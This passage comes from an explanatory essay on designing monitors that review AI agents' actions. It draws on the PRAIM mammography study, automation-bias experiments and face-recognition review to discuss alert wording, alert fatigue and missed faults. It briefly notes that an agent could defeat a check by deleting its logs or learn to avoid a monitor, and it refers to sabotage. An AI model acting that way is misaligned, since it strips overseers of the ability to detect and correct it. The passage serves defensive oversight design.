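The distinctions between "nothing found", "not checked" and "cannot tell" suggest four separate messages. The table gives possible wording for a tool that checks an agent's actions.

| Result | Possible message |
|---|---|
| Checked and clear | "Checked all 212 actions. None reached the 2% threshold." |
| Checked but inconclusive | "Checked all 212 actions. Could not tell whether the user authorized action 87." |
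| Not checked | "Not checked. The monitor does not cover this agent." |
| Check failed | "The check stopped after 140 of 212 actions. No result." |

Only the first message should make a reviewer less suspicious. "Not checked" provides no evidence either way. "Inconclusive" may be a mild warning. If a tool is inconclusive for 30% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones, an inconclusive result raises a 10% probability of a fault to 25%. A failed check could also be a warning if an agent can cause the failure, for instance by deleting its logs.

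If all four messages were equally prominent, they would become another source of alert fatigue. A tool that was inconclusive about 5% of 10,000 transcripts would produce 500 messages. Clear results can appear as a single count, with details for anyone who wants them. For the others, the FAA's guidance offers a useful principle. The failure of one sensor among several may not need an alert, but the failure of the only sensor should produce one. Similarly, a failed check might interrupt a reviewer only if no other monitor covers the same work.

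Clinicians in the experiment may have confused "clear" with "inconclusive", which is a good reason for a tool to separate the two. The experiment does not show that different wording would prevent the mistake. A developer could test this by giving reviewers the same transcripts with either a blank space or an explicit message, and counting how many harmful transcripts they pass in each case.

### Labelling normal mammograms in Germany

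The PRAIM study evaluated a tool that labels some examinations as normal, occasionally issues a warning and otherwise shows nothing. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination independently. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI software, and the other 201,079 formed the control group.

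The AI put a "normal" label on examinations that it rated highly unsuspicious, which was the case for 56.7% of the women. It rated 1.5% highly suspicious, and for these it showed a warning only if the radiologist had already judged the scan unsuspicious. The AI gave no verdict on the rest, much as under Chow's rule for uncertain cases.

Radiologists saw a warning for 2,233 women, or 0.9% of the AI group. They changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. There were about ten warnings without a diagnosis for every cancer found, whereas older mammography software produced thousands of false marks for each additional cancer.

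The table shows results per 1,000 women, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive cancers | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The small difference in recalls could be due to chance. More than half the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous, so patients may benefit less than the higher detection rate suggests.

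The warnings can account for most of the improvement, since 204 cancers among 260,739 women is about 0.8 per 1,000. Showing the warnings late may have helped avoid false alarms, because radiologists had to form their own opinion first. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* similarly found fewer false alarms with interactive marks than with marks that appeared automatically.

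The effect of the "normal" label is harder to determine. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the label, 30 seconds on those without a label and 99 seconds on those with a warning. The label may not have caused the faster reading, because scans that an AI rates as unsuspicious are probably quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group.

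The label might also have made radiologists overlook cancers. In the AI group, they found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 examinations labelled normal. In the control group, where radiologists could not see the label, they found it in 25 of the 107,164 examinations that the AI had classified as normal. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. Eisemann and colleagues did not test this difference, but a simple calculation suggests that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

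Other figures are more reassuring. Radiologists sent 5.2% of the examinations labelled normal to a group discussion, compared with 5.1% of the equivalent examinations in the control group, so they were still willing to disagree with the AI. Even if the label had caused them to miss 16 cancers, the warnings helped them find many more. Both the AI and the radiologists may have missed some cancers, and only follow-up over two to three years can show how many.

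PRAIM was an observational study, so the radiologists chose when to use the AI. They could see the "normal" labels in their case list before choosing, and some used the AI software for those examinations and other software for the rest, so the AI group had a larger share of examinations that the AI had labeled normal. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis to give more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, given who read them and what the AI predicted. A test with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no effect, which supports the method but cannot rule out every other difference between the groups.

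Some of the authors worked for Vara, the company that makes the AI. A randomized trial that gave some radiologists only the warnings and others both warnings and labels would provide better evidence of whether the labels help.

### The cost of silence

A quieter tool can preserve a reviewer's attention, which matters because testers caught few dangerous commands after 50 permission prompts. But it can also lead to complacency, with people no longer checking because the tool has usually been right.

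Zhou's experiment included a third display, which hid any bag that the aid judged safe. Students found this unacceptable when the aid was right 70% of the time. When it was right 90% of the time, they rated this display the most trustworthy of the three, although most of the differences in ratings were not statistically significant. Yet at that accuracy, the aid would hide from reviewers three of every 30 bags that contained a forbidden item.

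PRAIM's researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, the recall rate would have been 15% lower, and reading work would have fallen by more than half. These results strongly support automation in that setting, but they depend on an AI that rarely labels a cancer normal. An overseer of AI agents may not know whether a monitor is that reliable, especially if an agent could learn to avoid it.

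When a tool is allowed to show nothing, its remaining alerts can also become harder to judge. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) studied this with face recognition, where the tool reports a match if two photographs score above a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but those that remain involve people who look more alike.

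The researchers took false matches from four commercial systems and divided them into three bands. The loosest held matches that would pass a threshold with a false-match rate of one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The strictest held those that would pass even at a rate of one in 1,000,000 to one in 100,000. They then asked 801 untrained people to judge 12 pairs each, nine of which showed different people.

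Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band and 21% of those in the strictest. Their sensitivity (*d*′) fell from 1.81 to 1.24. They did not know the system's decisions, so automation bias cannot explain the decline. In real use, seeing those decisions might make them accept even more false matches.

A stricter setting can still leave fewer errors overall, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. Among a million comparisons of different people, a false-match rate of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and a rate of one in 100,000 produces ten. If reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the looser setting and 21% at the stricter one, about 85 errors would remain at the looser setting and two at the stricter one. But an organization that had measured its reviewers only at the looser setting would overestimate how well they could catch false matches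 at the stricter one.

Reviewers in the experiment probably performed close to their worst within each band, because the researchers chose the highest-scoring pairs. But the photographs were of better quality than many in real use. Reviewers also caught false matches from some systems more often than from others, even though the systems were about equally accurate.

The same effect could occur with AI transcripts. A monitor with a low threshold might flag many routine file deletions that a reviewer can dismiss in seconds. Raising the threshold would remove most of these alerts and leave harmless transcripts that closely resemble sabotage. Each remaining alert would take longer to review, so the workload might fall less than the number of alerts.

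Developers can check what a tool misses by having people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. This works well for common failures but poorly for rare ones. In the earlier example of ten harmful transcripts among 10,000, a tool with 90% sensitivity leaves one harmful transcript among about 9,800 unflagged ones. A random sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including it. Planted faults avoid this problem, but they test only for faults that someone thought to plant, while a random sample might reveal a kind that nobody expected.
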